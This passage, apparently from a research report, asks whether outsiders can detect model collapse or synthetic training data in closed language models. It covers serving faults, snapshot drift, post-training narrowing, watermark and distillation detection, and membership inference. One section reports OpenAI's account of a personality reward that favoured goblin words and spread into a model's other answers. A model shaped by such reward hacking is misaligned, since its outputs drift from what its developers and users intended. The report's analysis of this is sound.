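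Reasoning can also raise the cost, and users of GPT-6 Astra can't turn it off. If a model wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each 500-token answer and the provider charged for both, the 9,400-dollar test would cost about 47,000 dollars.

Caching can help or harm, depending on what the provider stores. OpenAI's prompt caching makes repeated prompts cheaper by reusing the processing of repeated input. Reusing stored answers, however, would break the assumption that the samples are independent. If a service returned each stored answer ten times, 470,000 replies would contain only 47,000 separate draws. Gao and colleagues note that Fireworks AI disclosed one form of answer reuse, semantic caching, which matches requests by meaning.

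OpenAI regularly changes the model behind the name "chat-latest", most recently in October 2026, so a tester who used that name over several weeks could mix answers from two models in one sample.

### When the earlier version is gone

Old versions are useful because losses add up over generations. In the earlier bell-curve example, the share of values beyond three original standard deviations fell from 0.27 to 0.16 percent over ten generations. Detecting that drop takes about 28,000 samples from the first and last generations. Detecting the loss between the first two generations takes more than two million, because the change is much smaller.

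Providers rarely keep a version available for that long. OpenAI plans to shut down the GPT-5 and o3 snapshots on 11 December 2026, 16 and 20 months after the dates in their names. It plans to retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027 and announced this only three months ahead, although it promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. OpenAI says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

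Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, and requests to the model fail once it is retired. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2026, exactly a year after the date in its name. Li and colleagues tested that model in 2025, but outsiders can no longer repeat the test through the standard API with a better prompt or a larger sample.

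Anthropic acknowledges that retirement deprives researchers of models they need for comparisons, and it has committed to preserving the weights. But preserved weights only help outsiders if Anthropic lets them query the model. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but still offers on the API by request.

More queries to the new version can't make up for a small sample from the old one. To detect that a one-in-10,000 answer has become half as frequent, a tester would need about 200,000 answers from the old version, even with unlimited new ones. An archive of 10,000 old answers would contain the rare answer about once, so its absence from a new sample of the same size would be very weak evidence of a decline.

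While a version is still available, a tester can save its answers for later comparison, along with the snapshot name, prompts and settings. The 470,000 answers in the main example would fill only about a gigabyte. But the archive covers only the prompts someone thought to send. If speakers of a dialect later notice that a model no longer uses certain words, an archive of answers about theorems won't show whether an earlier version did.

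## If a model's outputs change, can an outsider tell why?

Suppose an outsider has saved a closed model's answers, sends the same prompts to its successor and finds fewer rare answers. Synthetic data could be the cause, but developers change many other things between releases, and several of them also make answers narrower or worse. An outsider can rule out some of these causes easily. Post-training is the hardest to separate from collapse, partly because developers often use model-written text for it.

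### What a fixed snapshot rules out

Collapse happens during training, so it can't affect weights that stay the same. If a snapshot gives worse answers in September than in July, and the provider has kept its promise not to change it, the cause must lie outside the weights, for example in the serving software or a filter. Collapse is therefore an unlikely explanation for complaints that a named version has got worse since launch.

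A difference between two snapshots has more possible causes. A tester can send each prompt to both versions within a few minutes, so that a fault in the whole service affects both samples. But the provider might run only one of them at lower precision, or filter their answers differently. Even if it serves both in the same way, the comparison doesn't show which part of the training caused the difference.

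| Cause | What it predicts | Outside test |
|---|---|---|
| Early collapse | Rare content declines over successive models, on every platform | Compare several snapshots on several platforms |
| Other changes in training data | Losses follow a subject, language or source that the developer removed | Compare common and rare items within each subject |
| Post-training | Default answers narrow, but the model may still give the rare ones on request | Ask for the missing content directly; compare base models if the developer offers them |
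| System prompt (hidden instructions from the provider) | The change appears in the app but not in the API | Send the same question through both |
| Retrieval from the web | Answers narrow only when the model can search | Switch off web access |
| Routing between models | Answers come in two kinds, with different lengths or speeds | Request each model by name |
| Numerical compression | Small changes across many prompts, possibly within one snapshot | Repeat saved prompts on the same snapshot |
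| Safety filter | More refusals, mostly on sensitive topics | Count refusals separately |
| Serving fault | A sudden start and end; differences between platforms | Test several platforms at once, and again after a repair |

Some of these causes can look exactly like collapse to an outsider who measures only how often an answer appears overall. If a provider starts sending 30 percent of questions to a smaller model that gives a certain rare answer half as often, the answer's overall frequency falls by 15 percent. The same drop would occur if the original model still handled every question but had become 15 percent less likely to give that answer.

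Refusals can distort a diversity measure even more. If every refusal has the same wording, the chance that two random answers are both refusals is the square of the refusal rate. When the rate rises from 10 to 40 percent, this chance rises from 1 to 16 percent, even if the other answers are as varied as before.

Asking directly for the missing content is a useful test, but neither result is conclusive. A model that produces a rare dialect when asked may still have stopped using it unprompted. If the model can't produce the dialect, post-training may have suppressed it.

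### GPT-4 in 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared OpenAI's March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on eight tasks, using a temperature of 0.1 and the default system prompt. In one task, they asked whether a number was prime and told the model to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent.

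Many readers took the first version of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen et al., 2023) as proof that GPT-4 had deteriorated. That version tested whether GPT-4 could identify primes, using 500 numbers that were all prime. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) added 500 composite numbers and found that the March snapshot nearly always answered "prime" and the June snapshot nearly always answered "composite". Because the original test used only primes, this change in GPT-4's usual guess looked like a collapse in accuracy.

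The 84 and 51 percent come from a revised test with 500 primes and 500 composites, where always giving the same answer would score 50 percent. The March snapshot's 84 percent is well above that, but it doesn't prove that the snapshot could test for primes. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from 1,000 to 20,000, and about 82 percent of the composites in that range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. A model that checked only those three divisors and called everything else prime would score about 91 percent. This shortcut would have failed on Narayanan and Kapoor's composites, because they excluded numbers with factors below 30.

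The clearer change was that the June snapshot of GPT-4 stopped writing out its steps, which shrank its average response from 638 characters to four. The same thing happened when Chen and colleagues asked it to count "happy numbers", which reach 1 if one repeatedly adds up the squares of their digits. Accuracy fell from 83.6 to 35.2 percent, and the average response shrank from 2,164 characters to 10.

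Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, what a model can do, from behaviour, what it does in response to a particular prompt. Pretraining provides most capabilities and takes months, whereas developers can fine-tune a model often and cheaply. They concluded in a 2023 presentation that there was no evidence of lost capability, but that users needed slightly different prompts to bring it out. This seems the better explanation of the missing steps, though the case would be stronger if someone had found a prompt that restored the June snapshot's accuracy on happy numbers.

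If OpenAI used the same pretrained model for both snapshots, newly contaminated web text in the pretraining data can't explain the difference. Synthetic fine-tuning data could still have contributed, since outsiders don't know what data OpenAI used. But the tests didn't measure rare content, and GPT-3.5 improved on the same questions where GPT-4 got worse. In *Scientific American*'s "Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time," study co-author James Zou said it was very difficult to tell whether either model was getting better or worse overall.

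### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

In August 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. A blog post titled *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025) said that Claude Code, the company's programming tool, "fell off a cliff", with worse edits, lost context and contradictions. The users were right that something had changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the trouble to three overlapping bugs in its serving infrastructure:

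- From 5 August, Anthropic sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8 percent of the model's requests at first and 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August.
- From 25 August, a configuration error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.
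- In late August, a change to the software that selects tokens exposed a compiler bug that could drop the most probable token. Anthropic confirmed that this affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it affected two other models.

The second and third bugs made unlikely text more common, whereas early collapse makes it rarer. If the two candidates for the next token have probabilities of 90 and 10 percent and a bug drops the more likely one, the model always produces the other. Someone who counted rare tokens could have mistaken the increase for a gain in diversity, although the bugs made the answers worse.

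Outsiders could also have compared platforms, because a Sonnet 4 that had lost knowledge in training would have lacked it on all three: Anthropic's own service, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. The second and third bugs didn't affect Bedrock or Vertex AI. Misrouting peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Vertex AI.

This comparison detects only large faults. Suppose a model normally answers 80 percent of benchmark questions correctly, but only 50 percent when a request goes to the wrong server. Misrouting would lower the average by 0.24 points at the initial rate and by 4.8 points in the worst hour. With 1,000 questions per platform, sampling error alone can produce a difference of 3 to 4 points, so the comparison would have missed the fault for most of August.

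A fault that affects few requests can still affect many users. If 1 percent of requests go wrong independently, a user who sends 35 requests has about a 30 percent chance of at least one bad answer. Anthropic reports that around 30 percent of active Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. Those errors weren't independent, because follow-up requests tended to go to the same server. Some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing, which made users' reports look contradictory.

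Anthropic's own evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Engineers found the causes by matching complaints to software changes, reproducing the compiler bug and reversing the changes. They couldn't reproduce that bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. Outsiders had none of these records. They also have only Anthropic's word that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

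Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, noted that serving bugs affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours. A tester who checked those models once a week could have missed the bugs.

### OpenAI's goblins

A developer can collect a lot of evidence about a change in its model's outputs and still leave much unexplained, as OpenAI's investigation of the goblin habit shows. The company compared answers to the same tasks during reinforcement learning and found that the reward for the "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers with creature words in 76.2 percent of the datasets. As the habit grew under the Nerdy prompt, it also grew by nearly the same proportion in answers without that prompt. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from that personality's training to the model's other answers.

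The fine-tuning loop that OpenAI describes, which reuses model outputs, may have strengthened the models' tendency to mention goblins. GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy personality, mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4.

This fits the loop, but it doesn't show how much the reused text contributed. GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI found the cause, so the reward may still have been active. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have had to train one version without the reused examples and another without the reward, and it describes no such experiment in its account.

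Outsiders could test one other cause themselves, the system prompt. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* describes a Wired report on a hidden instruction in Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming tool, that told the model not to mention goblins unless they were clearly relevant. OpenAI later published a command for running Codex without that instruction, so a tester can send the same prompts with and without it and measure its effect while the weights stay the same.

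OpenAI also argued that a general internet trend was not behind the habit, because it would have expected such a trend to spread more evenly across personalities. Outsiders can make the same comparison. A change that appears under only one personality probably comes from that personality's prompt or training, while a change that appears under all of them could come from web data or from a reward whose effects have spread.

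### Post-training can narrow answers without collapse

Post-training can remove rare answers even if people wrote all the data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the language model to earn high rewards without moving too far from its starting point. In the standard formulation, the ideal result is

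$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $r$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and a smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further. Suppose a prompt has two good answers, with probabilities of 90 and 10 percent, and the reward for the common one is higher by 0.2. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the common answer gains a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, and the probability of the other falls from 10 to about 1.5 percent. No model-written text is necessary for this.

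*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of such models, reports the same tendency. Their outputs have low entropy and are skewed towards likelier answers. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured where this tendency arises in Olmo 3, a family of open models with public training data and checkpoints from every stage. They generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and used sentence embeddings like those in SIGMA to calculate how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

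| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage, teaches a model to imitate example answers. The preference training in this study was direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the better answer in a pair. Preference training removed 23 points of diversity from the Instruct version but only four from the Think version, which had already lost most of its diversity during supervised fine-tuning.

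The largest loss therefore came from imitating synthetic examples. Think learned from about 2.3 million reasoning texts written by just two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. For such a model, post-training and synthetic data aren't competing explanations, because the post-training data were synthetic. Whether this counts as early collapse depends on whether the term covers a single round of learning from other models.

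The loss of diversity probably has a more specific cause than the use of generated text. Instruct started from Think after Think's first training stage and was then trained on examples from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. On the median task, it recovered 40 percent of the lost diversity. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the broader data, though retraining itself may have had an effect. They didn't fine-tune a version on human-written examples alone, so the results don't establish how much of the loss was specific to generated text.

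A model's outputs can also become less varied because it has improved and gives fewer wrong answers. To account for this, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct answers only. On a test of following instructions, 83 percent of the loss of diversity remained, compared with 38 percent on a set of Python problems. Outsiders can make the same correction wherever they can check the answers.

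The result also depends on the measure. In story writing, the Think version's variety of word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the distance in meaning between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A test that measured only wording would have shown a gain in diversity, even though the stories had become more similar in content.

Comparing the base models of two successive releases would be most informative. If the newer base model already lacked the rare content, the cause would lie in pretraining, while a loss that appeared only in the finished model would point to post-training. Outsiders can make this comparison with Olmo 3, but the leading closed models are normally available only after post-training.

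### Why different models give similar answers

If many developers train on the same AI-written web pages, their models might come to resemble one another. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found a strong resemblance when they sent 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each. In 79 percent of cases, the answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical embeddings. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a social media page.

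Jiang and colleagues say the causes of the similarity between models are unclear, and mention shared data pipelines and synthetic contamination as possibilities. They compared models at one point in time, so their results can't show whether similarity grew as the web filled with AI text. Similar human sources or similar post-training could have made the models alike before contamination mattered.

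It is also unclear how much of the similarity is abnormal. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the study's only reference point was pairs of answers to unrelated prompts, which naturally have little in common. Jiang and colleagues themselves call this a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, and found that 20 to 32 percent of those pairs had a similarity above 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but it is smaller than the first comparison suggested.

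Neither team has a human baseline. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the answers compared it to a river. This may be a sign of narrowing, or the models may have learned a comparison that people have used since antiquity. Schaeffer's team tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of them.

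Their prompt experiments are more directly relevant to finding the cause of a change. Answers varied more in meaning when the prompt asked for originality or told the model to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48 percent to 34 or 35 percent, although the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly. A provider could make answers less varied by removing a similar instruction from its system prompt, without changing the weights.

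Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, provide the comparison over time that *Artificial Hivemind* lacks. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, using 200 prompts per topic, and extracted 70 million factual claims from the answers. After grouping claims with the same meaning, they calculated

$$D = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of claims in group $i$. If a model makes 100 different claims equally often, $D$ is 100. If it makes some of them much more often than others, $D$ is lower.

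The diversity of claims mostly rose across models released between late 2022 and 2025, with Qwen the exception. GPT-5 scored highest among the models at 2,621, but an ordinary web search scored 3,110. Larger models made less diverse claims than smaller ones, so a developer could lower diversity just by releasing a bigger model.

This is evidence against a general narrowing of factual claims during a period when AI text was spreading on the web, but it doesn't rule out a loss of rare claims, because $D$ can rise even as they disappear. Suppose 1,000 common claims account for 90 percent of the claims a model makes and 1,000 rare ones account for the other 10 percent, with equal shares within each group. Then $D$ is about 1,384. If every rare claim disappears but the model now makes 1,400 common claims equally often, $D$ rises to 1,400. Wright and colleagues also chose only topics with reasonably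 good English Wikipedia articles, which leaves out the most obscure subjects.

Models that consulted web pages before answering gave more diverse claims, but Wright and colleagues warn that this benefit could disappear if AI-written text came to dominate the pages. A chatbot's answers could then narrow without any retraining, because of web contamination rather than model collapse.

### Claims that collapse has already begun

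A March 2026 post on the blog of *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, was titled "Model Collapse Is Already Happening, We Just Pretend It Isn't". In a passage quoted by Mind Matters, the post describes a "slow erosion of variance", with repeated sentence structures, hedging phrases and predictable rhythms. According to the post, readers have already felt this if a text ever seemed AI-generated to them even though it contained no specific error.

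That feeling is poor evidence of collapse. Post-training also produces a recognisable style, and a reader who notices it in one text hasn't compared that text with an earlier model's writing. The post likens collapse to photocopying a photocopy. This analogy fits replacement of the original data with model output, but not accumulation, which keeps the original data in the training set. *The Collapse of GPT*, an earlier news article in the same magazine, Communications of the ACM, more cautiously presented collapse as something that worries computer scientists.

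In the trade publication VKTR, Njeri (2026) writes that collapse is "already affecting organizations" and links this to AI-generated content that "increasingly dominates the web". Growth in AI text makes models more likely to train on it, but it can't show that a particular model has lost anything, or why. "Dominates" is also too strong for the web as a whole, given the estimates of 10 and 24 percent for mid-2026.

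Reports that coding assistants are getting worse need the same care. Serving faults explain at least part of Claude's problems in August 2025. In the GPT-4 study, less of the June snapshot's code ran as written. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the snapshot had started adding text around the code, and that the first version of the study didn't check whether the code itself was correct. They also mention an explanation popular among sceptics, that people notice more of a chatbot's limitations the longer they use it. That could produce complaints even if nothing had changed.

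### How much should narrower outputs change our minds?

A calculation with invented probabilities shows why narrowing alone is weak evidence. Suppose that before looking at any outputs, we think there is a 5 percent chance that a certain model is in early collapse. If it is, we would have a 90 percent chance of seeing its answers narrow. If it isn't, the chance is still 60 percent, because post-training and the other causes are so common. After observing narrower answers, the probability of collapse is

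$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.05}{0.90 \times 0.05 + 0.60 \times 0.95} \approx 0.073,$$

or about 7 percent. The observation is only 1.5 times as likely under collapse as without it, so it moves the estimate very little.

Repeating the observation with other diversity measures probably adds little evidence of collapse. If the developer's post-training had narrowed the model's answers, all of the measures would be likely to detect it, so their results are not independent. Ten independent tests that each favoured collapse by a factor of 1.5 would together raise its probability from about 5 percent to about 75 percent, but ten tests that all detect the same narrowing would raise it little more than one test does.

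A finding is stronger evidence of collapse if other causes are unlikely to produce it. Suppose the rare content also fails to return when a tester asks for it in many different ways on several platforms. If, among models whose answers have narrowed, this is 80 percent likely with collapse and 20 percent likely without it, the probability of collapse rises from 7 to 24 percent. To raise the probability from the original 5 percent to 50, all the evidence together would have to be 19 times as likely with collapse as without it.

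## Can outputs show that a model was trained on synthetic data?

Narrower answers would be better evidence of collapse if outsiders knew how much model-written text a model was trained on. Developers of closed models rarely disclose this, so researchers look for traces in models' outputs and in the probabilities models assign to text. Researchers can sometimes show that one model learned from another, mostly when the models are small or have public weights. None of the main methods measures the synthetic share of a closed frontier model's training data.

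| Method | What the tester needs | What a positive result suggests | Use on a closed frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the model with others trained on known data | Many reference models; answers or probabilities | Some of the training data were synthetic | Impractical |
| Look for the after-effects of a watermark | The watermark's secret key; many answers | The model learned from one provider's marked text | Possible if that provider cooperates |
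| Compare the model with its earlier version | Log-probabilities for supplied text; full outputs of possible teachers | A particular teacher fits best | Usually blocked |
| Test for one particular text | Usually log-probabilities for that text | The text was in the training set | Weak and usually blocked |
| Look for borrowed names and habits | Answers only | The model met another model's text by some route | Easy but ambiguous |

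### Small models with a known history

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Artifact Auditing*, test whether a developer used LLM-written data to build a classifier, a text generator or a statistical plot. Their auditor can't see the original data, but can collect human text for the same task and ask LLMs to write a synthetic version. For a classifier, such as a spam filter, the audit has four steps:

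1. Train ten reference classifiers on human text and ten on data that are partly or wholly synthetic.
2. Give each one 200 synthetic texts with known labels, and average the probability it assigns to the correct label.
3. Choose the threshold $\tau$ that best separates the two groups.
4. Repeat the measurement on the suspect classifier $C$, and call it synthetic if

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C(x_i)_{y_i} > \tau,$$

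where $y_i$ is the correct label for text $x_i$.

The method works because an LLM asked for spam tends to write very typical spam. A classifier trained on such text is more confident on similar text. Across three tasks and several mixtures of human and synthetic data, the audit was right 86.8 percent of the time. An auditor with the weights can optimise the test inputs directly, which raised accuracy to 94.4 percent.

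Wu and colleagues tested generators by having summarisation models summarise 200 news articles and measuring the overlap with human-written summaries. Models trained on human summaries produced more overlap, and the best overlap measure let the researchers identify models trained on synthetic data with 88.0 percent accuracy. They also trained an image classifier on scatter plots of known origin, which reached 96.6 percent accuracy, helped by the clearer gaps between categories in synthetic data.

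These accuracies come from test sets in which half the models were trained on synthetic data, and they don't give the rate of false alarms. If the classifier audit makes both kinds of error equally often, it wrongly flags 13.2 percent of the models trained on human data. If only one model in ten were trained on synthetic data, a flagged model would then have about a 42 percent chance of being one of them.

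These models are very different from a frontier model. Wu and colleagues started from BERT, DistilBERT and BART, small language models that predate ChatGPT, so their "human" reference models were almost certainly trained only on human-written data. Training 20 reference classifiers cost less than two dollars. Auditing an LLM would require training reference LLMs from scratch, which Wu and colleagues call impractical. They left LLMs out, although they expect the idea to carry over.

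Even a working version of the audit would be of limited use, because frontier developers almost certainly use some synthetic data, and the result is positive whether the share is 10 or 100 percent.

Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, apply a similar idea to language models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. They train some comparison models on a teacher's reasoning and others on reference answers only, then measure how well each predicts the teacher's reasoning. They use these results to convert a suspect's score into a p-value, the chance of a result at least that extreme if the suspect hadn't learned from the teacher. In their preliminary study, the test identified every distilled suspect at a significance level of 0.02. The test still requires comparison models, which nobody outside a large developer could build at the scale of GPT-6 Astra.

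### Watermarks that survive training

A provider can put a hidden mark in its text that carries over into models trained on that text. In one common scheme, the software combines the previous two tokens with a secret key and uses the result to pick a quarter of the vocabulary as "green" for the next position. It then multiplies the odds of each green token by about 20, which would raise their combined probability from 25 percent to about 87 percent. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can detect the mark by counting green tokens.

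Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, found that a model fine-tuned on such text acquires a faint preference for the same green tokens. With text-only access, they test for it as follows:

1. Prompt the suspect model with instructions like those that produced the watermarked text.
2. Keep only the tokens that follow pairs found in watermarked text, because the preference appears only after pairs the model met in training.
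3. Score each three-token combination once, and skip pairs that appeared in the prompt.
4. Count the green tokens and calculate how likely chance is to produce so many.

If the suspect never learned from the watermarked text, the number of green tokens $S$ among $N$ scored tokens follows

$$S \sim \text{Binomial}(N,\ 0.25).$$

Sander and colleagues scored 600,000 tokens. With a sample that large, a green share of 25.24 percent instead of 25 percent is enough to give a p-value of one in 100,000.

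The third step is essential because without it, the test falsely flagged models that had never seen the watermark, with an average p-value below $10^{-30}$. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) explains that a model may copy a green sequence from its context. With the third step, Sander and colleagues got an average p-value of 0.42, close to the 0.5 that a valid test should give.

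The test needs less watermarked data when the tester knows which texts the developer used. If the provider has kept the text it generated for the suspect's developer, the test works when only 1 percent of the fine-tuning data is watermarked, even without the suspect's weights. A tester who doesn't know which texts were used needs about 5 percent with the weights and 10 percent without them. The text-only test takes around 10,000 queries and 1.5 million generated tokens, which costs about 30 dollars at GPT-5.6 Sol's price.

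This method controls false alarms better than the others and could work on a closed model. But the tester needs the key, because a different key produces different green lists, which make the count look random. An outsider would have to persuade the provider that holds the key to run the test or lend the key, and each key covers only that provider's marked text.

Failing to detect a watermark's trace is weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on synthetic data, because the source model may not have used a watermark or the developer may have rephrased its text. Later training can also weaken the trace. In one test, a second round of fine-tuning on human text raised the p-value from $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-8}$. In a smaller test where all the training text was watermarked, the trace almost disappeared when the watermark depended on the previous four tokens instead of two.

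A tester also can't convert the p-value into a synthetic share, because the p-value depends on the learning rate too. Raising the learning rate tenfold on the same text moved the p-value from about $10^{-32}$ to $10^{-58}$. These experiments used 7-billion-parameter models fine-tuned for three passes over about 14 million tokens. They don't show that the trace would survive in a pretraining set of trillions of tokens, where marked text would probably be scarce and the model might see it only once.

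### Finding the teacher

Without a watermark, a tester can still ask which of several possible teachers a model learned from. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, do this by comparing a model $S$ with an earlier version $R$. They collect each candidate teacher's answers $y$ to a set of prompts $x$ and compute

$$f = \ell_R(x,y) - \ell_S(x,y),$$

where $\ell$ is the average negative log-probability per token. A high score means that the later version predicts this teacher's text much better than the earlier one did.

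The subtraction matters because some text is easy for any model to predict. Suppose the old version's loss was 0.8 on teacher A's text and 1.5 on teacher B's, and the new version's is 0.7 and 0.9. The model has moved much further towards B, since its loss fell by 0.6 on B's text and only 0.1 on A's, even though its loss is still lower on A's. In experiments with 19 student models and four candidates, the difference identified the right teacher every time. Plain probability never identified two of the three teachers. The method also picked DeepSeek-R1 out of ten candidates for all seven public models known to have learned from it.

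Deciding whether a model had any teacher is harder. Rawat and colleagues detected distillation in 13 of the 19 students, but in only one of the seven that had learned from Llama 3.3, which doesn't write out long reasoning. They then removed the true teacher from the candidates to check whether the test would wrongly identify another model as the teacher. It made no such errors when they had set the threshold using other students of the same teacher, but made five in 19 when they had set it without any students of that teacher. An investigation of an undisclosed pipeline would usually resemble the second case.

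Rawat and colleagues' method, which they call black-box, requires log-probabilities for text that the tester supplies, and closed models' APIs generally don't return these. It also needs a suitable earlier version and the teacher's full reasoning, which closed reasoning models often hide. When the researchers hid DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and kept only its answers, accuracy fell to zero.

A positive result is again weak evidence of how much synthetic data a model was trained on, because in one set of experiments the correct teacher ranked first after only 32 training examples. It may not identify the origin of the content either. If one model writes a text and another rephrases it, nobody knows which of them the test would identify. The same uncertainty presumably applies when a model rephrases a human text, and the rephrased version may keep the rare facts that matter for collapse.

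Where developers publish enough documents, these can show more about a model's training than its outputs can. Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026), in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, argue that using one model to generate, rewrite or filter another's training data leaves little or no trace in the second model's weights. Their system, ModSleuth, traces these dependencies through papers, dataset descriptions and code. For four well-documented releases, it found 1,060 dependencies, including some the developers didn't know about, in chains of up to eight steps. It finds only dependencies that somebody has declared, so it can't do the same for a closed model with a short model card.

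### Membership inference

Membership inference is a way to test whether a particular text was in a model's training set. Models tend to predict text they have trained on slightly better than similar text they haven't, so the tester checks whether the model gives the text an unusually high probability. In a large pretraining set, a text is one among billions and the model may train on it only once, so the effect on its probability is very small.

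Researchers often report the result as an AUC, the chance that a random training text scores higher than a random one from outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5. In *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025), four standard scores had AUCs of 0.58 to 0.68 in a pretraining test. On reasoning written by a teacher model, their AUCs were 0.44 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

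In stronger attacks, the tester trains some reference models with the text and some without it, then checks which group the suspect model resembles. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) did this with models of up to 1 billion parameters in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, training the reference models on more than 20 billion tokens of web text. The attack worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. If the scores of training texts and outside texts follow bell curves of equal width, a test with an AUC of 0.7 that wrongly flags 1 percent of outside texts finds only about 6 percent of the training texts.

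A test for whether a model trained on particular texts can look more accurate than it is when the texts used to check it come from different periods. Testers who lack a list of the training data may use old web pages as likely training texts and pages from after the model's cutoff as texts outside it. The two groups then differ in topics and vocabulary, so a score can separate them without detecting training. Synthetic text adds another confound, because models can often predict model-written prose well without having trained on it.

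Pooling texts doesn't solve this. At an AUC of 0.7, the average scores of 100 training texts and 100 outside texts would differ by about five standard errors. But pooling makes a small difference in date or style between the two groups just as clear, and the tester couldn't tell whether that difference or training caused the gap.

Even if a tester proved that one AI-written page of 1,000 tokens was in a training set of 10 trillion tokens, the rest of the set could be almost entirely human-written or largely synthetic. Testing a random sample of AI-written pages would at best show what fraction of such pages the developer kept. To calculate the synthetic share, the tester would also need to know how many tokens those pages contributed and how large the whole training set was.

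### Traces in gpt-oss

In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, two models with public weights that outsiders can examine for clues about its closed models. The model card, *gpt-oss*, describes the training data only as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. It also says that the tokenizer, the fixed list of tokens, extends the one used for GPT-4o and o4-mini.

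*What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* uses the weights of GPT-oss to argue that GPT-5 was trained on phrases from adult websites. In GPT-oss, the tokens for some Chinese phrases from adult and gambling sites have embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model) with unusually large values. The author then asked GPT-5, through the API, to translate 50 such tokens four times each. GPT-5 reliably understood some and failed completely on others, which suggests that only the first group appeared in its training data.

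The translations are better evidence than the embeddings. One reader objected that the size of an embedding mixes many factors and that only controlled training runs could separate them. Recognising a phrase shows that a model has encountered it, but not where. The phrases that GPT-5 knew tended to have more search results on GitHub, with a correlation of 0.448. GPT-5 may have learned them from GitHub, or they may just be more common everywhere.

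None of this concerns synthetic data. To detect training on synthetic data the same way, a tester would need a token that appears in model output and almost nowhere else.

Rawat and colleagues looked for a teacher model whose outputs might have been used to train gpt-oss, and the strongest candidates were DeepSeek-R1 and an early version of Alibaba's QwQ. They consider the result highly uncertain. They had no suitable earlier version of gpt-oss for comparison, so they used GPT-2 XL, a far older model. Their other tests suggest that both candidates may have learned from OpenAI's o1. If so, gpt-oss could resemble them because all three were influenced by o1, even if OpenAI never used a Chinese model's output.

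### Borrowed names and habits

Some models identify themselves as another company's product. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) gives the example of the chatbot Spark answering that it was ChatGPT. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 black-box models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. The paper takes this as a sign that text from the best-known companies dominates fine-tuning data.

A model may call itself ChatGPT because its developer deliberately trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which sometimes include the name. But people also quote those answers on web pages, and a developer who crawls those pages can collect them by accident. A model that has learned nothing about its own origin may also just guess the most famous name, or the service may be running another company's model. If a model doesn't call itself ChatGPT, that is no more informative, because a developer can prevent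 the mistake with one line in the system prompt.

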